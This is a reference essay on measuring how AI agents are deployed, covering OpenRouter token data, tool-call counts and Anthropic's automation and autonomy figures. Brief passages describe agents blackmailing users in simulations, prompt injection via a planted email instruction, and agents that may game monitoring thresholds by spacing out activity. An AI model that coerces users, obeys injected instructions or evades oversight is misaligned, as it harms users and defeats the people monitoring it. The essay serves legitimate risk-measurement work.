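# Deployment Indicators for AI Agents: Which Measures Show That Agentic Risks Have Become Live

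## What a deployment indicator is and when a risk counts as live

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A deployment indicator is a repeated measurement of how people use agents, such as how many actions the agents take, which tools they have, how long they run unattended, or how much of their work anyone checks. A capability evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do under set conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The harm an agent can do depends on both its capabilities and how people use it. A model able to empty a bank account can't do so until someone connects it to one. If someone gives it the password, even a fairly weak model can wipe a disk.

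Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside Anthropic's, which describes a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. The tool-based definition above follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage records. This definition is practical because a company can count tool uses but not independence. The choice of definition also affects which systems are counted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, includes only systems that can reliably use tools at least three times on their own and can change things on a computer as well as read them. A chatbot that looks up one web page per question would not qualify,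 but may well be included in a count based on tool use.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. A person gives it a goal. A language model reads the goal, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and outputs a tool call, which is a request to use an outside function such as reading a file or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user, or until the user stops it.

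Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates the loop with an agent that files expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, that message becomes the newest result in the loop, and the agent might then ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The same account divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment of files, websites and systems within reach. Customers can change everything except the model after the developer has finished testing, so the developer cannot determine from tests before release how risky the agent will be in use.

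*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) links five attributes of tools to risk. One is whether a tool can change something, such as by sending a calendar invitation, or only read information, such as the calendar itself. The others are generality, stakes, breadth of use and whether an AI helped to write the tool.

### Four kinds of agentic risk

Agentic risk is the risk of harm from what an agent does, through error, misaligned behaviour, misuse or the combined effect of many agents.

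Error is the most familiar of these. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, describes an agent that reportedly deleted the entire final cut of a Swedish reality competition show's coming season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server.

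Misaligned behaviour means an agent pursues something its developer and user did not intend, and may do so competently. Stein cites simulations in which agents blackmailed their users.

Misuse is when a person, not necessarily the agent's owner, uses an agent for a harmful purpose. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will process. For example, an email in the user's inbox might contain an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Stein notes that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

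Many agents together can do harm even when each one behaves acceptably. The usual precedent is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs fell into a destabilising feedback loop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate what interacting agents might do, although those trading programs were much simpler than today's agents. A modern counterpart would be an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw deposits at once. Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

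### When a risk is live

In this reference's own working definition, a risk is live when the needed ability, access, scale of use and gap in oversight all exist in real deployments. The definition does not require a past accident, because an accident comes too late to be a useful test. The agent bank run could therefore count as live even though, unlike the film-editing accident, it has not happened.

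These conditions must all hold for the same agents. If many agents can only read documents and a few unsupervised agents have access only to a test server, mass deletion is not a live risk. In the Swedish case, all the conditions held: the agent could issue delete commands, it had access to the server, one agent was enough to cause the harm, and apparently nobody checked the command before it ran. For a bank run, agents with payment tools have the ability and some of the access, but the event also requires a great many agents holding a great deal of money, and evidence of that is missing. The scale required therefore depends on the harm, and under this definition it is a matter of judgement.

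"Real deployments" is used here in the sense of Chan and colleagues, who count an agent as deployed if it is in use at all, whether by the general public, by selected customers or only inside the organisation that built it. Outsiders are least likely to see internal use, and Chan and colleagues single out internal use at banks and cloud computing companies as especially important to know about.

Their paper made the early case for collecting such information. They called it visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they assessed three ways of getting it:

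- An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, for instance a header on its requests to a website, which shows the other party that an agent is involved and possibly which one. It can also carry details such as the agent's developer, user and tools.
- Real-time monitoring is automated screening of an agent's activity as it happens. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, can then halt the agent. This works without storing any records, and it suits clear rules such as spending caps.
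- An activity log is a stored record of what went into and came out of the agent. Investigators can use it to trace a harm afterwards, including one that took months to appear.

All three are mainly ways to supervise particular agents. Chan and colleagues mentioned their use as deployment indicators only in passing, noting that summary statistics based on identifiers could inform governments and the public about how far agents operate in high-risk settings. They were cautious about the whole programme. People who run downloadable models on their own hardware bypass the deployer. And once agents handle much of a person's business, information about the agents comes close to information about the person, so they asked for further study of the measures before anyone adopted them.

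Later work has mostly repeated the demand. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support identifiers and log analysis. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of their activities, which makes them in some ways easier to monitor than human agents, but that they act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act relies largely on companies' reports from before a product reaches the market, so authorities may have information that was accurate at the time but omits what matters now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists research on how people use agents, and on when their oversight shifts, as a key priority.

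### A simple model of uncaught harm

A short formula helps in reading the indicators. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let N be the number of actions that agents take in some period, c the share of those actions that are consequential, p the chance that a consequential action goes wrong, and q the share of failures that people catch in time. The expected number of uncaught harmful actions, H, is then:

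H = N × c × p × (1 − q)

If agents take a million actions and 1% are consequential, that makes 10,000 consequential actions. If 0.1% of those go wrong, there are 10 failures, and if people catch half of them, 5 get through. If agents instead take two million actions at the same rates, there are 20 failures, but if people catch 90% of them, only 2 get through. Expected harm falls by more than half even though volume doubles. At the doubled volume, expected harm would have grown if people had caught fewer than 75% of failures.

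Small changes in q matter most when q is high. A drop from 90% to 80% doubles H, because the share of failures that get through rises from 10% to 20%.

Some real figures resemble these terms but don't match them. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models and used its own model, Claude, to classify them. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have some form of human in the loop. The first figure differs from c because an irreversible action can be trivial, as an email to a customer usually is, while a reversible one can do serious harm, as when a company can restore a deleted database only at great expense. The second differs from q because a human in the loop may catch nothing. The 73% is an upper bound even on human involvement, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement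 where there was none. The study reports no failure rate, so it can't be used to estimate p.

The same gap runs through all the indicators, as the table shows.

| Indicator | Term it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token and tool-call volume | N | Whether the calls matter |
| Delegated share of use | q, loosely | Whether the person checks the finished work |
| Working time without human input | q, loosely | What the agent did in that time |
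| Human review per action | q | Whether reviewers notice failures |
| Web traffic from agents | N, on the web only | Agents that look like human visitors |
| Payments started by agents | N × c, for money only | Whether a person approved the payment |
| Available tools | c | Whether agents use the tools, and how often |
| Registered identities | N, as a count of agents | Agents that nobody registered |
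| Company reports | Mostly N | Whether the product is an agent at all |

No row observes p. Estimates of it have to come from capability evaluations and from records of incidents.

The formula breaks down in several situations, including those that worry people most. One is correlated failure. Suppose the 10,000 consequential actions in the example all depend on one model. If each fails independently one time in a thousand, there will be about ten failures and almost never more than 25. If instead there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty update makes them all fail together, the expected number is still ten, but there will usually be no failures and, rarely, 10,000 at once. Reviewers who can handle ten problems cannot handle that many, so q falls sharply too. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued use models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

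The term p describes accidents, which happen more or less at random, so it doesn't fit deliberate misuse well. An attacker chooses the action, repeats it until it works and looks for places where nobody is checking. A handful of calls may be enough, too few to notice in a count of total volume. Stein proposes watching whether particular tools, such as password-guessing programs, come into wide use.

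H also gives no extra weight to rare, very large harms. It counts a misdirected email and a wrecked power station as one harmful action each. Weighting actions by the severity of the harm would help in theory, but the worst events are too rare to show up in usage records. If a million independent actions pass without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about three catastrophes per million actions, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion actions would still produce about 3,000 catastrophes. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that monitoring by averages "creates false confidence" in regulated fields such as audit, finance and healthcare, and proposes variation in an agent's behaviour as a further signal. Anthropic concedes that its reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. Its method also leaves out any group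 of tasks that only a few customers perform, where an unusual danger might first appear.

Some harms arise only from many actions taken together. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period. Each decision might look defensible while a bias becomes entrenched, and the worst effects might be visible only across many companies.

### Validity, availability and resistance to gaming

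Three tests apply to every indicator. Validity is how closely a number tracks what it is taken to measure. Availability is who can obtain the number, how often and in how much detail. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for an interested party to change the number without changing the underlying reality.

The worry about gaming goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, which can happen without any cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in it. A relationship that held in the ordinary range may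 fail outside it. Intervening to raise the score can cut the link between the score and the goal. Other people can exploit the measure for their own goals. Failure outside the ordinary range is a real problem for agents. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample concerned software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works, and a link between volume and harm learned there may not hold in medicine or finance.

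Some English ambulance services gamed a response-time target. From 2002 the government published ratings of each service, known as a trust, that depended heavily on whether it reached 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the number of trusts meeting the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. Part of the rise was false, because staff in around a third of trusts had "corrected" response times by hand. One trust's records showed a large spike at exactly eight minutes. The measure's validity was also doubtful, because the share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening varied fivefold, which gave each trust some influence over which calls counted toward its score.

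Bevan and Hamblin still conclude that much of the gain was real, because the health inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had raised reported performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20%. The inspectors could estimate this because they had the full distribution of response times; the headline percentage alone would not have shown the spike. Availability is therefore partly a defence against gaming, and a company that publishes one average for its agents gives outsiders little chance of making the same check.

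Agents might game the indicators themselves. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) predicts that advanced agents will keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out bursts of transactions, and recommends changing, hidden metrics like those financial auditors use. Hidden metrics are harder to game, but the public cannot check them, and public information is already scarce. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in for the 30 products they studied.

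## Token and tool-call volume in providers' records

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A thousand tokens of English come to roughly 750 words. Companies that run models already count tokens because they charge by them, so producing a token total takes almost no extra work. Token totals give some indication of N, the number of actions that agents take, but the number of tokens behind one action varies enormously. Tokens are also not a standard unit, since two models can split the same text differently, and a customer who switches models may therefore use more tokens for the same work (AI Builders Digest, 2026).

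### Why an agent uses more tokens than a chat

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the software running an agent has to resend everything at each step. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the files the agent has read and the history of every tool call so far. Each step then adds a little new text and produces a short reply. A chat program also resends the conversation, but most conversations have few turns and few tool definitions. According to SaaStr, a publication for software founders, one agentic task can use far more tokens than a hundred human chats.

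The growth is faster than it may seem. Let P be the fixed material re-sent at each step, d the text that each step adds to the history, o the model's output per step and n the number of steps. Then:

Total tokens = nP + d × n(n − 1)/2 + no

The number of tokens used to re-send history grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

Take two invented designs for an agent that handles a customer's refund request.

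| | Lean design | Heavy design |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions and tool definitions (P) | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Steps (n) | 5 | 20 |
| Text added to the history per step (d) | 400 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Model output per step (o) | 200 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Total tokens | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Tool calls (every step but the last) | 4 | 19 |
| Refunds paid | 1 | 1 |

The heavy design uses twenty times as many tokens as the lean one to pay the same refund. But the lean agent would also use 400,000 tokens if it served twenty customers, so the total alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

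Real tasks can use far more tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, build a game, and reported that the 52-minute session used about 700,000 fresh input tokens, 32.5 million cached tokens and 148,000 output tokens. More than 97% of the tokens were cached, meaning they were parts of prompts that the provider had already processed and saved from an earlier request. Cached tokens still count toward the total, though on the leading models they cost a tenth as much as fresh input, or less.

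### OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens

The most detailed public records come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models run by many companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, concentrating on the 13 months to November 2025. Three of the five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

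For each request, the researchers had metadata (the time, the model, the token counts and whether the model had called a tool) but not the text. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on labels that an automatic classifier had assigned to about 0.25% of prompts and responses.

The paper identified tool use by the "finish reason", a code that records why the model stopped writing. If the model stopped to call a tool, all the tokens in that request counted as tool-call tokens. Those tokens' share of the total rose through 2025, apart from a spike in May that came mostly from one large account. Because a single customer can distort this measure, it is a poor basis for a threshold.

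Prompts also grew about fourfold after early 2024, from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, while responses grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Programming accounted for most of this growth. Coding requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, and programming rose from roughly 11% of token volume in early 2025 to more than half late that year.

The tool-use figure is a share of tokens, not requests, so longer prompts distort it. Suppose half of all requests end in a tool call and average 9,000 tokens, while the rest average 1,000. Tool use then accounts for 90% of tokens. If agents start including longer histories in their prompts, the share rises further even with the same number of tool calls.

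Shares of requests avoid that problem. SaaStr reports several from a talk by Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, who co-wrote the study. In mid-2026, about 55% of requests to one leading model family offered the model tools. The model used them 83% of the time, so 46% of responses ended in a tool call. An earlier SaaStr article, *The Real Data on AI Agents*, reports a rise from under 5% to over 25% in twelve months for Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. The two articles may cover different models, so their figures don't show a trend.

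### The claim that agents overtook humans

In 2026 OpenRouter began publishing a direct comparison of agents with people. Each month it labels every API key, the code that identifies a customer's program, as agentic, human or mixed, using signals such as how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. By this definition, agentic keys first used more tokens than human keys on 6 February 2026, and by the last week of September they used about seven times as many. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts October's total at 790 trillion tokens, nearly 25 times January's. The agentic share was 76%, up from 8% a year earlier.

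The label describes how a key was used over a month, not who or what started each request. If a company runs a chatbot and an agent on the same key, all of that key's tokens get one label. A program that sorts thousands of documents in quick succession might look like an agent even though it changes nothing. The seven-to-one comparison also excludes mixed keys.

Whether agents had overtaken people also depends on which tokens one counts. In September, output and reasoning made up around 1% of tokens on agentic keys but around 12% on human keys. So although agentic keys used seven times as many tokens overall, they generated only about 60% as much text as human keys did.

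*Agent Token Usage Reaches 5.2x of Humans, but Real Bills Are ~2x* (2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion in OpenRouter's August data, but that agents' actual bills were only about twice as large. It describes these token volumes as weekly, but they are almost certainly daily, since SaaStr reports that OpenRouter expected to handle about 28 trillion tokens in a single week. Agentic use had grown fourteenfold in six months and human use 2.8-fold. However, PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, which covers the same data, reports that cached tokens accounted for nearly all of the relative growth.

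### What other providers publish

SaaStr estimates that OpenRouter's 28 trillion tokens a week are roughly 1% of the world's total. If so, providers were processing about 2,800 trillion tokens a week in mid-2026, and nearly all of them were recorded only in private logs.

A few of those companies release selected figures. Vercel, which runs a router for business applications, publishes a monthly index. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes traffic of tens of trillions of tokens a month. In July, customers spent 37% more while the average price per token fell 13.6%, which implies that token volume grew by nearly 60% in one month.

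OpenAI has released comparisons of its business customers' token use. PPC Land reports that output tokens have roughly doubled at the typical firm and increased more than seventeenfold among the top tenth of firms since April 2025. Because these figures are ratios, nobody can use them to calculate the total number of tokens or the share due to agents.

OpenAI comes closer to reporting agent use separately in its Codex figures, but it counts people instead of tokens. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and that 25.6% had delegated more than eight hours' work. A model estimated those times, and the sample was 0.1% of individual users who let OpenAI train on their queries. A person who delegated a large task only once counts the same as one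 who does it daily. Even so, the size of delegated tasks is more informative about risk than another token total would be. OpenRouter's monthly labels remain the clearest public split between agentic and human volume.

### What moves tokens without moving actions

Price is probably the strongest influence on token volume. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell 83%. In the last four-week comparison, tokens grew 39% and spending hardly grew. Part of the fall in price came from customers switching to cheaper models. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-source models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half by the summer,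 while token volume nearly tripled.

Caching lowers the price further. In OpenRouter's example, which uses the list prices of Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, a million typical agentic tokens cost about $0.51 with 87% of them cached, compared with $2.08 without caching. When repeated tokens are that cheap, a developer has little reason to trim an agent's history.

Excluding cached tokens from the count introduces a different error, because the share of tokens served from cache changes over time. The median provider on OpenRouter served 44% of agentic prompt tokens from cache in January and 85% in September. At those rates, an agent that did the same work in both months would appear much less active in September, because its uncached tokens would have fallen from 56 to 15 per hundred prompt tokens.

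Reasoning tokens are text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Providers count them as output, so a hard mathematics question can use thousands of tokens without any effect on the world. They matter less for agentic totals because output, including reasoning, makes up only a small part of those totals.

Splitting one task among several agents has a larger effect, because each agent carries its own copy of the instructions. Five agents with 10,000 tokens of instructions apiece send 50,000 tokens in total before starting work. Pike warns in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that wasteful work can easily go unnoticed when many agents run in the cloud. But the extra agent may be checking the first one's work, in which case the additional tokens go with less expected harm.

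Risk can also rise with little change in token volume. An agent that gains access to a payment tool may use only a few hundred more tokens than before, for the tool's definition.

A 25-fold rise in token volume between January and October is hard to explain by longer prompts and cheaper models alone, so people are very probably giving agents more tasks too. Token totals can't show how many more, or whether any of the new tasks are dangerous.

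### Whether tool calls are the better unit

Tool calls correspond more closely to actions than tokens do. In the refund example, the two designs differ twentyfold in tokens but less than fivefold in tool calls. A tool call also has a name and contents, so an analyst can distinguish reading a file from deleting one. Anthropic, for instance, sorted nearly a million tool calls by reversibility, which would be impossible with a count of tokens.

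The raw number of tool calls is also unreliable. An agent can write a short script that deletes a thousand files and run it with one call, while reading a thousand files one by one may take a thousand harmless calls. Developers also redesign agents to make fewer calls. PPC Land describes a media-buying system that replaced twelve separate calls with a single buyer agent to save tokens, though the advertising it bought presumably stayed much the same.

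Failed calls also add noise to tool-call counts. In a live demonstration, Clark sent 213 tool calls to an open model at one provider and got an error. The errors disappeared when Clark switched to another provider running the same model. If an agent repeats a failed call until it works, a simple count includes every attempt as a separate action.

The finish reason also misses some tool use. A model can call several tools in one response, which has only one finish reason. Some providers also run web searches on their own servers during a request, so the model never stops to hand over a call. A record that a request offered tools shows only what the agent could have used, as does a count of tool downloads.

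Tool calls are therefore only a modest improvement on tokens unless the record includes which tool ran, whether the call succeeded and whether it could change anything. With those details, a provider could count completed payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and begin to measure N × c. The public metadata from routers lacks most of these details.

### Inflating and hiding the count

"Tokenmaxxing" is slang for running up token use as though it were an achievement in itself. The title of an interview by Asplund, *Augusto Marietti, CEO of Kong, on the end of tokenmaxxing*, suggests that the fashion was fading by 2026. A firm that ranks its staff by token use gives them a reason to waste tokens. At OpenRouter's example price, an employee could add 100 million tokens for only about $51 by leaving an agent to reread a large folder.

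Companies mostly describe waste, with no sign that anyone was padding a score. Willison (2026) quotes a 404 Media report on leaked recordings from the consultancy Accenture, in which the firm's agentic AI strategy lead said that non-engineers were driving much of its token use. A colleague said that converting PDFs to plain text was one of the big uses. According to PPC Land, a KPMG survey found that 49% of leaders had scaled back agent projects when running costs exceeded the value, and that only 35% could fully see what their AI systems cost to run. Such waste makes token volume a less reliable indicator, just as cheating would, because a later fall in tokens may mean only that someone found a way to convert PDFs with fewer tokens.

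Vendors have an interest in reporting large totals. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5% on what customers spend, and in August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. *OpenRouter & Stripe* (Casado, 2026), an article published by a16z, welcomed the deal under the heading "Tokens are the new dollars". This interest affects which number gets attention, since a 44-fold rise in tokens is more striking than a 7.6-fold rise in spending. It doesn't make the figures false, and OpenRouter itself published the caching data that make its headline figure less impressive.

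For an outsider, raising OpenRouter's token total would be expensive but not prohibitive. Adding one per cent to October's volume would take 7.9 trillion tokens, which would cost about $4 million at $0.51 per million tokens, and less on a cheaper model.

If a regulator tied obligations to agentic volume, companies would want to keep their numbers low. OpenRouter labels traffic as agentic based partly on the pace of requests and the frequency of tool calls. A developer could add pauses, bundle several calls into one script, or mix agent and chatbot traffic on the same API key. Any of these might change the label without changing what the agent does.

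### Who can see the records

OpenRouter's rankings are unusual in that anyone can look them up. They show which models customers use and, in part, which applications. OpenRouter credits traffic to an application only if the application sends identifying headers with its requests, as Willison (2025) explains in a post about a plugin that sends them.

However, Tunguz notes in *Model release exhaustion* that OpenRouter's rankings exclude traffic on the leading laboratories' own services. The 33 million tokens from Willison's raccoon game, for example, went straight to OpenAI because the session ran on a Codex subscription. OpenRouter's traffic also leans towards cheap models. Tunguz calculates that in one week of August 2026 the typical mix cost about $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and its models scored about 23% below the best available. SaaStr calls the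 data a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume comes from outside the United States, but that doesn't make it representative of the most capable models, whose agents can do the most damage and whose traffic is most likely to be missing.

Companies that run models hold much better records. Their logs can show which tool a model called, the inputs and often the result, at least for requests that pass through their systems, but the companies decide what to release and when. Large businesses may also send their requests through a private gateway, such as those Kong sells, which keeps a full count of the requests inside the business.

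Open models, which anyone can download, are even harder to track. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert's own estimates rely on how well start-ups that host these models are doing and on the models' share of OpenRouter's tokens, because the big cloud companies do not seem to break down their usage by type of model. Hosted use is at least billed, but tokens from models that people run on their own hardware appear in nobody's total. A criminal who wanted an agent to work unobserved would therefore have good reason to run the model this way.

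## The share of AI use that is delegated rather than collaborative

The automation share is the share of AI use in which a person hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. It is an attempt to measure how closely people work with a model, which token and tool-call totals do not show. The main source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the formula for uncaught harm, the automation share is loosely related to q, the share of failures that people catch, because someone who works through a task step by step has more chances to notice a mistake than someone who sees only the result.

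### How the Index sorts conversations

The Index puts each conversation into one of five modes, which it groups under two headings.

| Mode | What the person does | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
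| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

The request "Translate this document" is directive. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop. Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration, but the distinction determines whether a conversation counts as automation. The learning mode is also broader than the word "collaborative" suggests, since it can include a one-line factual question, which then counts as augmentation.

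For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) took a week's sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, and a million records from its API, which customers' own software uses to send requests to the model. Claude labelled each anonymised transcript by answering a standard set of questions about it. The researchers saw only the combined answers, and they left out any task with fewer than 15 observations.

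This protects users, but it means the researchers can check few of the labels by hand. When they added new measures in that report, they compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations, which staff were allowed to read because the users had sent feedback to the company. For API traffic, they used internal and synthetic data. Anthropic is confident that the new measures point in the right direction but doesn't treat any of them as exact.

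### The figures from January 2025 to February 2026

The table's figures up to November 2025 come from Anthropic's summary of the January 2026 report. The February 2026 figures come from a third-party summary, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). PPC Land gives the same February figure for augmentation.

| Claude.ai sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
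| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the five modes. The full January 2026 report puts augmentation in January 2025 at 56%, one percentage point higher than the summary does.

In the August figures, automation exceeded collaborative use for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. They suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks, or that the user base had changed. By November the directive share had fallen to 32%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations,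 had encouraged more collaborative use.

A change in the labelling model accounts for much of the swing. Appel and colleagues labelled the March data with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the August data with Claude Sonnet 4. When they relabelled the August conversations with the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, so four of the seven points by which automation rose between March and August came from changing the model. With the older model's labels, augmentation would still have led by about 51% to 45% if about 4% of conversations fitted no mode, as in the published August figures. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for November, and the four-point fall in automation that followed is no larger than the difference between the two earlier models. The rise since January 2025 is probably real but small, and the data are too weak to show a sudden turn towards delegation and back.

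The one-point change in February 2026 is even weaker evidence of a shift toward collaboration. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) attributed the slight rise in augmentation to the learning and validation modes. Simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, also became more common, so some of the added collaboration may have been people looking up facts.

API traffic is far more automated. Appel and colleagues put the automated share at 77% in August 2025, and it was still about three quarters in November. Anthropic says the share "decreased sharply" in February 2026 but gives no figure in that passage. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

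The API figure also differs in that it is a share of individual requests. Each record is a single prompt and response, and nothing in the data links one request to the next, so a step in a long collaboration can look like a complete handover. The sample also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small calls that Claude labels as separate tasks, so a single agent can account for many of the requests.

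### The autonomy scale and the change of method in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people used Claude, because sessions increasingly consisted of long-running work by agents. The company began sampling continuously instead of for a week at a time, labelled what each conversation produced, and reported chat together with Cowork, its agent for general office work. The combined figures therefore don't directly continue the old Claude.ai series.

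The June report relied heavily on a scale that Anthropic introduced in January. Claude uses it to rate how much decision-making the user left to it, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Mathematics, translation and simple questions score lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest because making them involves choosing among many possibilities.

Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people were producing, and about two thirds came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

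The design of a product seems to affect how much people delegate, independently of the model's ability, which is a good reason to track deployment as well as capability. Among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This comparison matters because Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, so the overall difference could reflect people giving more freedom to better models.

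The same data give some support for using token counts as an indicator of delegation. Across types of output in chat and Cowork, average autonomy and median token use had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation compares kinds of work, so it doesn't make a provider's token total a measure of delegation.

### Why delegation is a weak guide to danger

Anthropic measures autonomy separately from automation, and it uses translation to explain why. When someone asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, the conversation counts as automation because the user has handed over the whole task. But Claude has little to decide, since the text largely determines the answer, and a clumsy translation is rarely dangerous.

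The two measures can rank the same products in opposite orders. In November 2025, API traffic was much more automated than Claude.ai traffic, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Tasks on Claude.ai were also larger. Claude estimated that they would take a person working alone 3.1 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for API tasks. Much of the delegation in the API figure may therefore be small, closely specified jobs such as sorting emails into categories.

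The opposite error, missing a dangerous action because the work was collaborative, matters more for safety. Suppose an engineer and an agent spend an hour refining a plan to reorganise a customer database, and the agent then carries it out on the live system. The conversation could well count as task iteration, and so as augmentation, even though the agent's action could destroy the company's records. The autonomy scale wouldn't reliably identify it either, because the engineer made many of the decisions, and a harmless computer game might score higher. Both measures describe how a person and a model divide the work, so neither can substitute for c, the share of actions that are consequential.

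Labelling a whole session "delegated" or "collaborative" also leaves out how the user and the AI divide the work within it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Whether such a session is "delegated" therefore depends on which decisions one counts. Execution decisions matter more for risks such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

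The typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average. A session with several rounds of human input can therefore contain about 40 actions, most of which the person never specified. Operating software, which includes deploying and running it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions over the seven months, so more of this work was reaching systems in use.

People who delegate more can still supervise competently. In sessions where the user showed expert knowledge of the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Yet Claude found verifiable evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 28–33% of sessions with users of intermediate or greater expertise and in only 15% of those with novices. Experts may delegate more because they can specify the task precisely and recognise a bad result. The study can't show whether the finished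 work later caused harm. It also excludes sessions that ran without a person taking part. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably the most delegated.

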